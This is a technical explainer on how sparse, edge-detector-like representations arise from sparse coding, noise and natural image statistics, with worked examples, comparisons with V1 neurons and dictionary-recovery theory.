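# Do sparse, feature-like representations arise without supervision from sparse coding and noisy inputs?

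## What is a sparse, feature-like representation, and what counts as learning one without supervision?

A sparse representation describes each input with a few active elements out of a large set. In an artificial neural network, the elements are units, also called neurons, and each unit outputs one number for each input. Neuroscientists study sparse representations because many cells in the visual cortex fire rarely and respond to specific patterns. Researchers who try to understand AI systems are also interested in them, because a unit that responds to one recognisable thing is much easier to interpret than a unit that responds a little to everything. Networks sometimes develop such units from unlabelled data, and there are several competing explanations for this.

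In an idealised sparse, feature-like layer of 10,000 units, a photograph of a car activates a few hundred units, and the rest output exactly zero. Each active unit has detected an edge at one place, such as the dark line under the bumper or the slope of the windscreen. A photograph of a horse activates a different few hundred. Real networks come fairly close to this. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained a layer of this size on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small colour photographs, and many of its units came to resemble edge detectors.

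### Inside the network

Their network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the input x is a list of 3,072 numbers. The network computes

$$z = W_e x + b_e, \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z), \qquad \hat{y} = W_d h + b_d$$

and training adjusts the weights W and the biases b to reduce the squared error ‖x − ŷ‖², summed over all the pictures. Bricken and colleagues added random noise to each picture on the way in and asked for the clean picture on the way out, which makes theirs a denoising autoencoder.

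The list h is the hidden layer. Each unit multiplies every input number by a weight, adds up the results and adds its bias to get its pre-activation. ReLU, the function max(z, 0), then turns negative pre-activations into exactly zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, giving the unit's activation. A negative bias therefore works as a threshold. Suppose a unit has a bias of −1.5. A strong edge in the right place gives a weighted sum of 2.1, so the activation is 0.6. A faint edge gives a weighted sum of 0.9, so the pre-activation is −0.6 and the activation is zero.

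The 3,072 weights leading into a unit can be arranged as a small picture of its receptive field, the pattern that drives it. (A living neuron's receptive field is the pattern of stimuli that makes it fire.) Two shapes are common. A Gabor filter is a small patch of light and dark stripes at some angle, fading out towards its borders. It is the usual model of simple cells in the primary visual cortex, or V1. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) describes these cells' receptive fields as localized, oriented and selective for structure at a particular scale. A center-surround filter is a spot with a ring of opposite sign around it. It is the usual model of the ganglion cells that carry signals out of the retina.

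On the output side, each unit has its own column of W_d. The reconstruction is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its unit's activation, plus a constant. The columns are called atoms, and together they form a dictionary. This dictionary has 10,000 atoms for 3,072 input numbers. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, define a code as overcomplete if it has more elements than the input has effective dimensions, as this one does.

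Because the network is overcomplete, it could copy any picture perfectly without learning features. Its 6,144 units are enough to give each input number two units, one to pass on positive values and one to pass on negative values with the sign flipped. The error would be zero, but no unit would detect edges. Accurate copying therefore doesn't require features, so when they do appear, something else must be responsible.

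### Sparse, localized and feature-like

People often use these three words for the same networks, but they are different properties.

A representation is sparse when only a small share of its units is active on any one input. Neuroscientists call this population sparseness. They use "lifetime sparseness" to mean that a single neuron responds to only a few of the stimuli presented to it. The usual measure of lifetime sparseness is kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are compared with a Gaussian. A unit that is nearly always quiet and occasionally very active has high kurtosis.

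"Localized" is about weights: a unit's large weights all sit in one region of the input. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, measure this with the inverse participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{IPR}(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}.$$

If all 3,072 weights have the same size, the ratio is 1/3,072. If 30 weights have equal size and the rest are zero, it is 1/30, and for a single nonzero weight it is 1. The ratio measures how few weights matter, so one still has to check that they are neighbours. A localized unit has sparse weights, but its activations need not be sparse.

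A unit is feature-like if one recognisable cause in the world accounts for its activity. There is no agreed formula for this property. For images, researchers mostly judge it by looking at receptive fields, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with biology is qualitative.

A representation can easily have one of these properties without the others. The copying network above is maximally localized, with an IPR of 1 for every unit in use, yet about half of those units are active on any picture and none detects a feature. A unit that responds to daylight could be feature-like even if it is active on half of all photographs and draws on the whole image. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, showed that a single model neuron can learn a localized edge detector from natural images with no restriction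 on how often it fires.

A network's activations can be sparse without representing features, and this may be the most important case. In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) found that nearly 90% of activations were zero in GPT-nano, a very small language model with ReLU units, although it was not trained to produce them. They trace this to the first steps of training, when the usual loss functions push weights in the negative direction, which drives pre-activations below zero. The same drift appeared in a simpler network trained on random numbers, where there are no features to find. A high count of zeros is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned recognisable features.

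### Sparsity that comes from dead units

Even the count of zeros can be misleading. The table shows invented activations for two layers of six units in response to the same three photographs.

| | Layer A: car | Layer A: horse | Layer A: ship | Layer B: car | Layer B: horse | Layer B: ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
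| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 5 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Unit 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On every photograph, both layers have two active units out of six, with the same values, so any score computed on one photograph at a time will rate them as equally sparse. But in layer A each photograph activates its own pair of units, while in layer B units 2 and 5 are active on every photograph and the other four never respond. Deleting those four dead units would change nothing, except that the remaining layer would be active 100% of the time. Bricken and colleagues call this kind of sparsity misleading for that reason. The definition in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) guards against it by requiring that the zeros follow patterns that depend on the input.

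The same problem occurs in brain data. *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* (Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno, 2021) proposes checking for it by computing the average correlation between the lists of neural responses to different stimuli. The average is about zero if different stimuli activate unrelated sets of neurons. For the table, it is −0.45 in layer A and 0.85 in layer B. In recordings from seven areas of macaque cortex, the values were between 0.59 and 0.98. The recorded neurons were not dead, but some were much more active than others whatever the animal was looking at, which is enough to make a population look sparse.

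Unresponsive cells can make a population sparse even when the responsive cells are not selective. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* reports that half the cells recorded in rats did not respond to any of the simple sounds tested, and that the cells that did respond were broadly tuned. The unresponsive cells are not exactly equivalent to dead units, because they might have responded to other sounds.

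### Three meanings of "without supervision"

In the plainest sense, learning without supervision means learning from data that has no labels. An autoencoder qualifies because its target is its own input, but an image classifier does not, even if its early layers learn edge detectors. Some of the most useful experiments on localized receptive fields are supervised by this definition. Ingrosso and Goldt trained networks to distinguish two classes of artificial image that differ in how far correlations between pixels extend, and Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, analysed the same kind of task. Lufkin and colleagues suggest viewing it as a pretext task for self-supervised learning, where the targets come from the data itself. That seems generous, since someone still has to label each input with its class.

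A stricter meaning of "without supervision" is that designers also don't explicitly impose sparsity. The survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) separates inherent sparsity, which results from an activation function such as ReLU, from sparsity that designers induce explicitly. The standard way to induce it is an L1 penalty, which adds λ Σ|hⱼ| to the loss, so larger activations hⱼ increase the loss and λ sets how strongly. Another way is to keep only the k largest activations and set the rest to zero. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are overcomplete autoencoders that interpretability researchers usually train on another network's activations to find meaningful directions. They need no labels but do have a sparsity constraint, so they are unsupervised only in the first sense.

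The third meaning is that the features weren't built into the network or the data. A convolutional network gives each unit a small window and reuses the same weights across the image, so its receptive fields are localized before training starts. Cropping photographs into tiny patches has a milder effect of the same kind, as does whitening, which removes pairwise correlations between pixels. Brito and Gerstner used whitened images for most of their results. When they only partly whitened the images, a network of four neurons learned receptive fields that spread over most of the patch, and more localized ones formed only in larger networks whose neurons competed with each other.

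Few experiments pass all three tests. The autoencoders that Bricken and colleagues trained on raw pixels come close. They had no labels and no penalty, and every unit had access to the whole image. But Bricken and colleagues deliberately added noise, and whether that noise amounts to an implicit sparsity penalty is a mathematical question.

### Efficient coding and the price of a spike

The idea that a nervous system should use few active neurons owes a lot to the physiologist Horace Barlow. Much of sensory input is redundant because it can be predicted from the rest of the input or from past experience. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) proposed that sensory relays recode their messages to reduce this redundancy while losing little information. This is the efficient coding hypothesis. In his version, the relays save impulses by using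 few for common inputs and more for rare ones.

Barlow treated a nerve fibre in a short time interval as either firing or silent. If it fires with probability p, it can carry at most −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. At p = 0.5 that is 1 bit, or 2 bits per impulse. At p = 0.01 it is only 0.08 bits, but 8 bits per impulse. Sending 100 bits therefore takes 100 fibres and an average of 50 impulses at p = 0.5, or about 1,240 fibres and 12 impulses at p = 0.01. Firing rarely is the better code if neurons are plentiful and impulses must be kept to a minimum.

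Barlow speculated that at the highest level very few neurons, perhaps only one, might be active at any instant. Using exactly one limits how many things a code can represent, according to a tutorial by the neuroscientist Bruno Olshausen. With 100 units, a code that activates one at a time can represent 100 things, while one that activates five at a time can represent about 75 million and is still fairly easy to read.

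Forty years later, in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow concluded that he had been right about the importance of redundancy but wrong to stress compression. The two human optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, while V1 probably has about a billion neurons, so the representation becomes overcomplete instead of smaller. He now argued that the brain needs codes in which the inputs it has to tell apart share few active neurons.

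The metabolic explanation is that each impulse uses energy, which limits how many neurons can be active at once. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated that impulses account for 47% of the energy that rodent grey matter uses for excitatory signalling, and predicted codes with at most 15% of neurons active at once. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, calculated a tighter limit for humans, with enough energy for about 1 neuron in 312 to send a strong signal at any moment. Both limits are calculated from energy use rather than from counts of active neurons, although Bricken and colleagues cite the 15% figure as an estimate of how many neurons fire. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports direct measurements from the upper layer of V1 in awake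 macaques, where about 0.5% of neurons reached half their maximum response to a given natural image.

Low activity does not prove that the cortex is optimising for it. In *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, Berkes, White and Fiser compared ferrets at different stages of development, and rats awake and under anaesthesia, and their results went against the predictions of a sparse coding model. These results are not decisive, because *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* reports that models built to be sparse can become less sparse as they learn. I would put more weight on a different gap in the metabolic account, which explains why few neurons fire but not why they respond to edges, since layer B in the table uses as little energy as layer A.

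### The rival answers

The oldest answer is that sparsity has to be imposed. Olshausen and Field trained a model on natural images to be both accurate and sparse, and it developed receptive fields like those of V1. In support of this view, Lufkin and colleagues note that principal component analysis and autoencoders without regularization tend to learn weights that span the whole input.

Bricken and colleagues argue that noise is enough to produce sparse representations. They removed the sparsity penalty, added Gaussian noise to the inputs, and report sparse activations and receptive fields like those in biology. They suggest that handling noise may be the main reason for sparse coding, with energy saving as a secondary benefit. Barlow's 1961 argument deliberately left out noise inside the nervous system for simplicity.

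The remaining view is that feature-like representations arise from the data and the nonlinearity. Edges make the statistics of natural images far from Gaussian, and a nonlinear unit can detect that structure where a linear one cannot. Ingrosso and Goldt found that localized receptive fields emerged without a sparsity penalty but disappeared when they switched to Gaussian inputs with the same pairwise correlations.

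These answers can be partly true together, but they imply different results when an experimenter removes one ingredient. If sparsity has to be imposed, removing the sparsity penalty should remove the features, unless something else makes the representation sparse. If noise is enough, the features should survive without a penalty and fade as the noise goes to zero. If the data and the nonlinearity are enough, the features should survive when both the penalty and the noise are removed, and vanish when Gaussian inputs replace the images. Finding edge detectors in one more trained network does little to decide between these answers because, as Brito and Gerstner argue, a wide range of learning rules produces them from natural images.

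## How does a sparsity penalty turn unlabelled images into edge detectors?

The case for imposed sparsity rests largely on Olshausen and Field's 1996 model. Unlike the autoencoder described above, it has a dictionary but no encoder, so it finds the activations by solving a small, separate optimisation problem for each image.

### The loss and the two-step learning

Let x be the list of pixel values in a small patch of an image, d_j the atoms and a_j their activations, which may be negative here. The model assumes that a patch is roughly a weighted sum of atoms, and the loss for one patch is

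$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\|x - \sum_j a_j d_j\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j S(a_j).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. (Olshausen and Field don't halve it, which only changes the scale of λ.) The second term is the sparsity penalty. They tried |a|, log(1 + a²) and −exp(−a²) for S, and got qualitatively similar results with each. All three penalize activity less when it is concentrated in a few units than when it is spread out. For example, the activations (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same sum of squares, but |a| gives a penalty of 1 for the first pair and 1.42 for the second.

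Training alternates between two steps. With the dictionary fixed, the algorithm adjusts the activations for a patch until the loss stops falling. Then it keeps those activations and moves each atom slightly:

$$\Delta d_j = \eta\,\big\langle a_j\,(x - \hat{x})\big\rangle$$

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, η is a small learning rate and the angle brackets mean an average over many patches. Each atom moves towards whatever the reconstruction missed, in proportion to its activation. The penalty doesn't appear in this formula and affects the atoms only by suppressing weak activations in the first step. That leaves an error, and the atoms that stayed active change to reduce it. Over many rounds, the atoms become able to rebuild patches well even when most activations are close to zero.

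If every atom becomes ten times longer and every activation ten times smaller, the reconstruction is identical but the L1 penalty falls to a tenth. Minimizing this loss alone would therefore make the atoms grow without bound and shrink the penalty toward zero. Olshausen and Field prevented this by adjusting each atom's length to keep the variance of all the activations equal. A simpler fix, used in *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues, 2023), is to reset every atom to length 1 after each update.

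### What the model learned

Olshausen and Field first tested the algorithm on artificial images with known components. The images in one set combined a few bright or dark pixels, those in another combined a few gratings (stripes that cover the whole patch), and those in a third combined a few overlapping Gabor filters. Starting from random atoms, the algorithm recovered the right components each time. The gratings are the most informative case because the algorithm learned patterns that span the whole patch under the same penalty. A sparsity penalty favours whatever components the images are sparsely built from, with no built-in preference for edges or even for localized patterns.

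The main experiment trained 192 atoms on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, using the log(1 + a²) penalty. The photographs, each 512 × 512 pixels, were first whitened and filtered to remove the finest detail. The atoms settled after about 400,000 patches. The vast majority were localized, oriented and selective for one scale, although the atoms for coarse patterns spread over more of the patch. The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance.

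Simple cells in V1 respond to a range of stripe widths of about 1.5 octaves (an octave is a doubling), and their receptive fields are about twice as long as they are wide. The learned atoms averaged a range of 1.1 octaves and were, on average, 1.3 times as long as they were wide. Olshausen and Field also mapped each unit's receptive field with single spots, much as a physiologist might, and the results were very similar to the atoms.

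At the same penalty weight, the average kurtosis of the activations was 7 with the initial random atoms and 20 after training. Olshausen and Field attribute the positive kurtosis with random atoms to the penalty. So the penalty made the activations somewhat sparse before the model had learned any features, and learning edge-like atoms made them much sparser.

### Why an L1 penalty gives exact zeros

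The log(1 + a²) penalty shrinks weak activations but generally leaves them nonzero, whereas the L1 penalty sets many of them to exactly zero. The reason is easiest to see when the atoms are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others.

Let p_j = d_j · x be the projection of the patch onto atom j. With orthonormal atoms the loss splits into a separate problem for each unit, which is to minimise ½(p − a)² + λ|a|. For positive a, the slope of this expression is a − p + λ, which is zero at a = p − λ. If p is smaller than λ, that solution would be negative, so the best available value is zero. Negative projections work the same way with the signs flipped. The result is soft thresholding:

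$$a_j = \mathrm{sign}(p_j)\,\max(|p_j| - \lambda,\ 0)$$

Suppose the projections are (2.0, 0.4, −0.1) and λ is 0.5. The penalty λ|a| gives activations of (1.5, 0, 0). A squared penalty, λa², would divide every projection by 1 + 2λ and give (1.0, 0.2, −0.05), with no zeros. The results differ because the slope of a² approaches zero as an activation shrinks, while the slope of |a| keeps the same magnitude.

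If activations can't be negative, soft thresholding is ReLU(p − λ), the same calculation as the ReLU unit in the previous section with a bias of −λ.

When atoms in a dictionary overlap, one pass of thresholding is no longer enough. The standard method alternates between adjusting the activations to reduce the reconstruction error and applying a small soft threshold to them. Suppose atoms 1 and 2 have length 1, with d₁ · d₂ = 0.8, and the patch is 2d₁. The projections are 2.0 and 1.6, so thresholding each separately at 0.5 would activate both units, at 1.5 and 1.1. At the minimum of the loss, unit 1 has an activation of 1.5, leaving an error of 0.5d₁. The projection of that error onto atom 2 is 0.4, which is below the threshold, so unit 2 stays at zero even though atom 2 matches the patch quite well.

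A unit's response therefore depends on which other atoms are available to represent the image. Olshausen and Field (1997) proposed that this dependence explains the weak nonlinearities physiologists observe in simple cells.

### The noise hidden in the penalty weight

So far λ has been an arbitrary dial. It acquires a meaning if the loss is read as a theory of how the patches came about. Suppose that each activation comes independently from a Laplace distribution of scale b, with density exp(−|a|/b)/2b. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, and b is the average size of an activation. The activations combine the atoms into a patch, and Gaussian noise of variance σ² is then added to each pixel. Writing D for the whole dictionary and a for the list of activations, Bayes' rule gives

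$$P(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - Da\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{b}\sum_j |a_j|\right).$$

The most probable activations are the ones that minimise the negative logarithm of this expression. Multiplying that by σ² doesn't move the minimum, and it leaves

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Da\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{b}\sum_j |a_j|.$$

This is the sparse coding loss with an L1 penalty and λ = σ²/b. *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* (Olshausen, 1996) gives the same correspondence, but with twice the weight because it doesn't halve the error. Other penalties correspond to other assumptions about the activations. The log(1 + a²) penalty implies a Cauchy distribution (Olshausen and Field, 1996, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*), and a squared penalty implies a Gaussian one.

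The threshold of 0.5 in the example above corresponds to σ = 0.5 and b = 0.5. If σ doubles to 1, the threshold rises to 2 and all three activations become zero. When the data are noisy and real activations are usually small, a modest projection is more likely to be noise, so the best estimate is zero. The choice of λ therefore implies a noise level, even if no one adds noise to the images.

Noise in the images makes the code less sparse if λ stays the same. Rentzeperis and colleagues built images from known sets of activations, then added more and more noise without changing the penalty weight. Without noise, the L1 method found codes that were sparser than the true ones for most patches. As noise increased, the number of active units rose for all four methods they tested. In this model, noisier inputs give a sparser code only if the threshold rises to match, so a network trained on noisy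 inputs would need some way to learn a higher threshold.

As the assumed noise level σ goes to zero, so does the penalty weight λ. With orthonormal atoms, the coefficients that the penalty held at zero then become nonzero. But an overcomplete dictionary usually offers many ways to rebuild a patch exactly, and even a tiny L1 penalty selects the one with the smallest total activity. The code can therefore stay sparse even when the assumed noise is negligible.

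The probabilistic reading also explains where the loophole with the atom lengths comes from. Finding the most probable dictionary requires considering every set of activations that might have produced a patch. That takes too much computation, so the algorithm uses only the single best set, an approximation that Olshausen justifies by assuming that the noise is small. If each activation instead has an uncertainty of s_j, the expected squared error gains a term Σ s_j²‖d_j‖², which penalises long atoms because they amplify the uncertainty. Using only the best set drops this term, so the algorithm has to control the atom lengths separately.

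### Principal components and independent components

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the older way to find patterns in unlabelled data. It uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels to find perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variance as possible. On photographs, most of its components are waves that extend across the whole patch rather than edge detectors.

PCA produces waves that cover the whole patch because, over a large collection of photographs, the correlation between two pixels depends mostly on the distance and direction between them, and hardly at all on where in the patch they are. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, describe these components as global Fourier filters. An edge can be written as a sum of many such waves whose phases line up at one place, but pairwise correlations contain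 no information about phase. Olshausen and Field report that PCA gives identical-looking components for noise images that contain no edges, whose amplitude at each frequency matches that of natural scenes but whose phases are random.

Olshausen and Field showed the same limitation more directly with a picture of squiggly lines. They measured the joint statistics of all pairs of pixels up to 8 pixels apart and generated a new image with similar pairwise statistics, but the new image had no lines. When they used the joint statistics of 3 × 3 blocks instead, the generated image contained short oriented lines, so capturing oriented structure requires the joint statistics of at least three pixels.

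If the training data were Gaussian and whitened, so that the variance was 1 in every direction, the projection onto any atom of length 1 would have the same bell-shaped distribution. Every orthonormal dictionary would then have the same average loss, and the algorithm would have nothing to learn. Soft thresholding with a threshold of 2 would still set about 95% of the activations to zero, so the layer would be very sparse even though the atoms stayed random. The sparsity penalty produces edge detectors from photographs only because projections onto edge-like atoms have unusually heavy tails, which the algorithm can exploit.

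Independent component analysis (ICA) exploits the same heavy tails in a different way. It also treats a patch as a weighted sum of patterns, but it assumes no noise and exactly as many patterns as pixels. A matrix of filters W can then recover the activations exactly, as u = Wx. ICA chooses W to make the outputs statistically independent, which is a much stronger requirement than making them uncorrelated. Many matrices, including those chosen by PCA and ICA, produce uncorrelated outputs, because whitened data can be rotated in any way without creating correlations.

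Bell and Sejnowski passed each filter's output through an S-shaped function and adjusted the filters to maximise the joint entropy of the results. They trained 144 filters on 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes. The filters became localized and mostly oriented. Their outputs had an average kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 3.74 for PCA and 4.5 for a whitening filter with a one-pixel center and a surround. Most of the filters picked up very fine detail, unlike Olshausen and Field's. Part of this difference came from preprocessing, because Bell and Sejnowski obtained Gabor-like patterns at several scales when they used Olshausen's preprocessed images.

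ICA has no explicit sparsity penalty, which might seem to refute the idea that sparsity has to be imposed. It doesn't quite do so. Olshausen showed that this version of ICA solves the same probabilistic problem as sparse coding, with zero noise and a square dictionary. For a Laplace distribution of activations, the quantity to minimise is

$$\Big\langle \frac{1}{b}\sum_j |w_j \cdot x| \Big\rangle - \log|\det W|,$$

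where w_j is the jth filter. The first term is an L1 penalty. The second prevents the algorithm from dodging it by shrinking all the filters, because the determinant of W would go to zero and its negative logarithm would grow without limit. The S-shaped function in Bell and Sejnowski's method plays the part of the penalty, since its shape amounts to an assumption that the outputs have heavy tails.

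Bell and Sejnowski acknowledge this assumption, but say that ICA would find mostly heavy-tailed components in natural scenes even without it. This suggests that the sparsity comes mainly from the data. Their model's outputs are weighted sums with no threshold, so they are hardly ever exactly zero. By the definition in the previous section, the units are feature-like and have high lifetime sparseness, but most of them are at least slightly active on any patch.

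Bell and Sejnowski also objected to including noise in such models, because nothing in an image marks one part as signal and another as noise. Their filters at least show that a model can learn edges without assuming any noise. But their method, ICA, is less flexible as a result. Like PCA, it cannot represent noise separately from the image or use more patterns than there are input dimensions (Lewicki and Olshausen, 1999).

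### How well the atoms match real neurons

The early papers compared their atoms with V1 mainly by visual resemblance and a few averages. *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields* (Ringach, 2002) made a more demanding comparison. Ringach showed anaesthetised macaques rapid sequences of gratings, worked out each simple cell's receptive field from the gratings that preceded its spikes, and fitted a Gabor function to it. Dividing the width and length of the fitted patch by the spacing of its stripes gives two numbers that describe its shape regardless of size, position or angle. Both numbers are high for receptive fields with many elongated stripes and near zero for those with a single round blob.

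Gabor functions fitted the receptive fields of the 70 cells that passed quality checks well, as the theory would suggest. But sparse coding and ICA both predicted receptive fields with more stripes than the real ones had, and neither produced the blob-shaped fields that are common in macaque V1. ICA also differs from visual cortex when the images come in pairs, one for each eye. In *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis*, Hunter and Hibbard (2016) note that ICA units respond best only to certain offsets between the two eyes, at whole and half multiples of their stripe spacing. Recordings from visual cortex show no such restriction.

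One response is that the models weren't sparse enough. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, trained a network of 1,536 spiking units on whitened 16 × 16 patches, six units for every pixel. The network has no L1 penalty. Instead, each unit adjusts its firing threshold to keep its average rate near a low target, and units that tend to fire together develop stronger inhibition between them. The network learned small blobs, Gabor-like fields and long edge detectors, and their shapes covered the range found in Ringach's macaque cells. The comparison included only the 299 model fields and 116 of 250 macaque fields that a Gabor function could fit. It also covered only the range of shapes, which is easier to match than how common each shape is.

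The network also avoids a biologically implausible feature of Olshausen and Field's update, in which the change in one connection depends on the whole reconstruction, and so on the activity and weights of every other unit. A synapse could hardly have access to all that information. Zylberberg and colleagues used rules that need only the activity of the two cells a synapse connects and the strength of that synapse. They proved that their rule approximates the original one when activity is very sparse and uncorrelated. Sparsity therefore makes local learning work here, which is a benefit to the brain besides saving energy.

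The L1 penalty itself may also be at fault. It penalizes the total amount of activity rather than the number of active units, so it also shrinks the activations it keeps, such as the 2.0 that became 1.5 in the earlier example. A fixed penalty of λ per active unit would keep any projection above √(2λ) at full size. With λ = 0.5, that threshold is 1, and the example becomes (2.0, 0, 0). Finding the exact minimum with such a penalty is intractable for large overlapping dictionaries, so researchers use approximations.

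Rentzeperis and colleagues compared L1 with three of these approximations, using 500 atoms for 256 pixels. When they tuned each method to the same reconstruction error, L1 needed the most active units. When they fixed the level of sparsity instead, L1 needed about 5,000 atoms to match the accuracy that the best alternative reached with 500. Only that alternative regularly learned circular receptive fields alongside the oriented ones. L1 also learned them when a larger λ made its code equally sparse, but its error was about three times as large. The circular fields therefore depend on how sparse the code is, and the choice of penalty determines how much accuracy is lost at that sparsity.

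Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, attribute the problem to the image model instead. They replaced the standard model's sum of atoms with a rule that keeps only the atom with the largest absolute value at each pixel, because objects in a scene hide each other rather than add up. They compared this model with an otherwise identical additive one, and both learned their noise level and sparsity from the data. The occlusion model had a much higher share of blob-like fields, close to the high shares found in animals, and the difference remained when they fixed both models at the same sparsity. Changing the preprocessing altered the shares in both models, though. Since several different changes to the standard model produce blob-like fields, finding such fields in V1 doesn't show which change is right.

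Rearing experiments offer a different kind of test because they change the image statistics but not the species. In *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013) simulated six conditions in which researchers had raised cats. They filtered pairs of natural images to imitate what each group of cats saw, then trained three models on the results: ICA, k-means clustering and a probabilistic model called a product of experts.

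| Condition | What the cats saw | Main changes in V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe | One orientation in both eyes | More cells prefer that orientation, and more respond to both eyes |
| Orthogonal | Horizontal lines in one eye, vertical in the other | Each eye's cells favour the orientation it saw, and fewer respond to both eyes |
| Monocular | One eye covered | Nearly all cells respond only to the open eye |
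| Alternating | One eye open at a time | Both eyes are equally represented, but by separate cells |
| Partial monocular | One eye covered, with brief use of both | Both eyes are nearly equally represented, with few shared cells |
| Strabismic | Eyes pointing in different directions | All orientations are represented, with few shared cells |

All three models reproduced these changes qualitatively. This is better evidence than another set of Gabor filters, since a theory that fits normal animals could easily have failed to predict the changes. It doesn't favour any particular penalty, because three quite different algorithms did about equally well. It also doesn't show how much of V1's receptive field structure is learned from images, as Hunt and colleagues note that some of it exists before the eyes open and in animals raised in the dark.

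One proposed experiment, whose outcome is still unknown, would show young animals white noise that is sparser than natural scenes, mixed with some normal visual experience. If sparse coding is right, their V1 cells should develop highly localized receptive fields quite unlike those of normal simple cells.

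## When does sparse coding recover the true features of noisy data?

Olshausen and Field could check their algorithm on artificial images because they knew which gratings and Gabor filters the images were made from. Nobody knows the true components of photographs. The atoms a model learns from photographs look like edges, which are plausibly among the causes of an image, but a dictionary can reconstruct its inputs well without containing the patterns that produced them. Mathematicians have worked out some conditions under which this cannot happen.

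### The model and its harmless ambiguities

Suppose the data really do come from a dictionary:

$$x = Dz + e$$

D is a matrix whose m columns are the atoms, each with n numbers. Here z lists the true activations, not the pre-activations as it did earlier, and at most k of them are nonzero. The term e is noise. The task is to work out D and z from many examples of x alone.

Sparse coding cannot recover the order, sign or scale of the atoms from the data alone, but this is harmless. Each x stays the same if we renumber the atoms and their activations together, reverse the sign of an atom and its activations, or scale an atom up and its activations down by the same factor, as in the previous section. Fixing each atom's length at 1 settles the scale, and requiring non-negative activations settles the sign. Recovering the true features therefore means finding the right atoms in any order and at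 any scale.

Other ambiguities are more serious, and some of them remain even for someone who already knows D.

### Spark and coherence

In the noiseless case, infinitely many codes over an overcomplete dictionary D produce the same input, so the sparsest code is a sensible guess at the true one only if no other code is equally sparse. Whether the sparsest code is unique depends on the spark of D, which *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) introduced. The spark is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them cancels to zero.

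A code with fewer than spark(D)/2 active atoms is always the unique sparsest code for its input, as Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) show in their review *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*. If two different codes z and z′ produce the same input, then D(z − z′) = 0, so z − z′ has at least spark(D) nonzero entries. Since z and z′ together must have at least that many, if z has fewer than spark(D)/2, z′ must have more than spark(D)/2.

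The spark can be as high as n + 1, and random Gaussian atoms reach that value with probability 1. Calculating it for a particular dictionary, however, means searching through subsets of atoms, which quickly becomes impractical. Mutual coherence is much easier to calculate. It is the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms:

$$\mu(D) = \max_{i \neq j} \frac{|d_i \cdot d_j|}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

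The spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, so a code is the unique sparsest one if

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

Under the same condition, two practical algorithms are guaranteed to find that code. Orthogonal matching pursuit greedily adds the atom that most reduces the remaining error, refits the activations of all the atoms chosen so far, and repeats. Basis pursuit finds the code with the smallest total absolute activation among those that reconstruct the input exactly. This is the limit of L1 sparse coding as the penalty approaches zero.

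Three atoms of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, have a spark of 3, because any two are linearly independent but all three add up to zero. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so their coherence is 0.5, the lowest possible for three atoms in two dimensions. Both conditions then require k < 1.5.

A code with one active atom, such as (2, 0, 0), is therefore unique, but a code with two is not. The atoms add up to zero, so adding the same number to all three activations doesn't change the input. For example, (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −2) all produce the same x. Basis pursuit would choose (1, 0, −1), which has the smallest sum of absolute values, whichever of the three was the true code.

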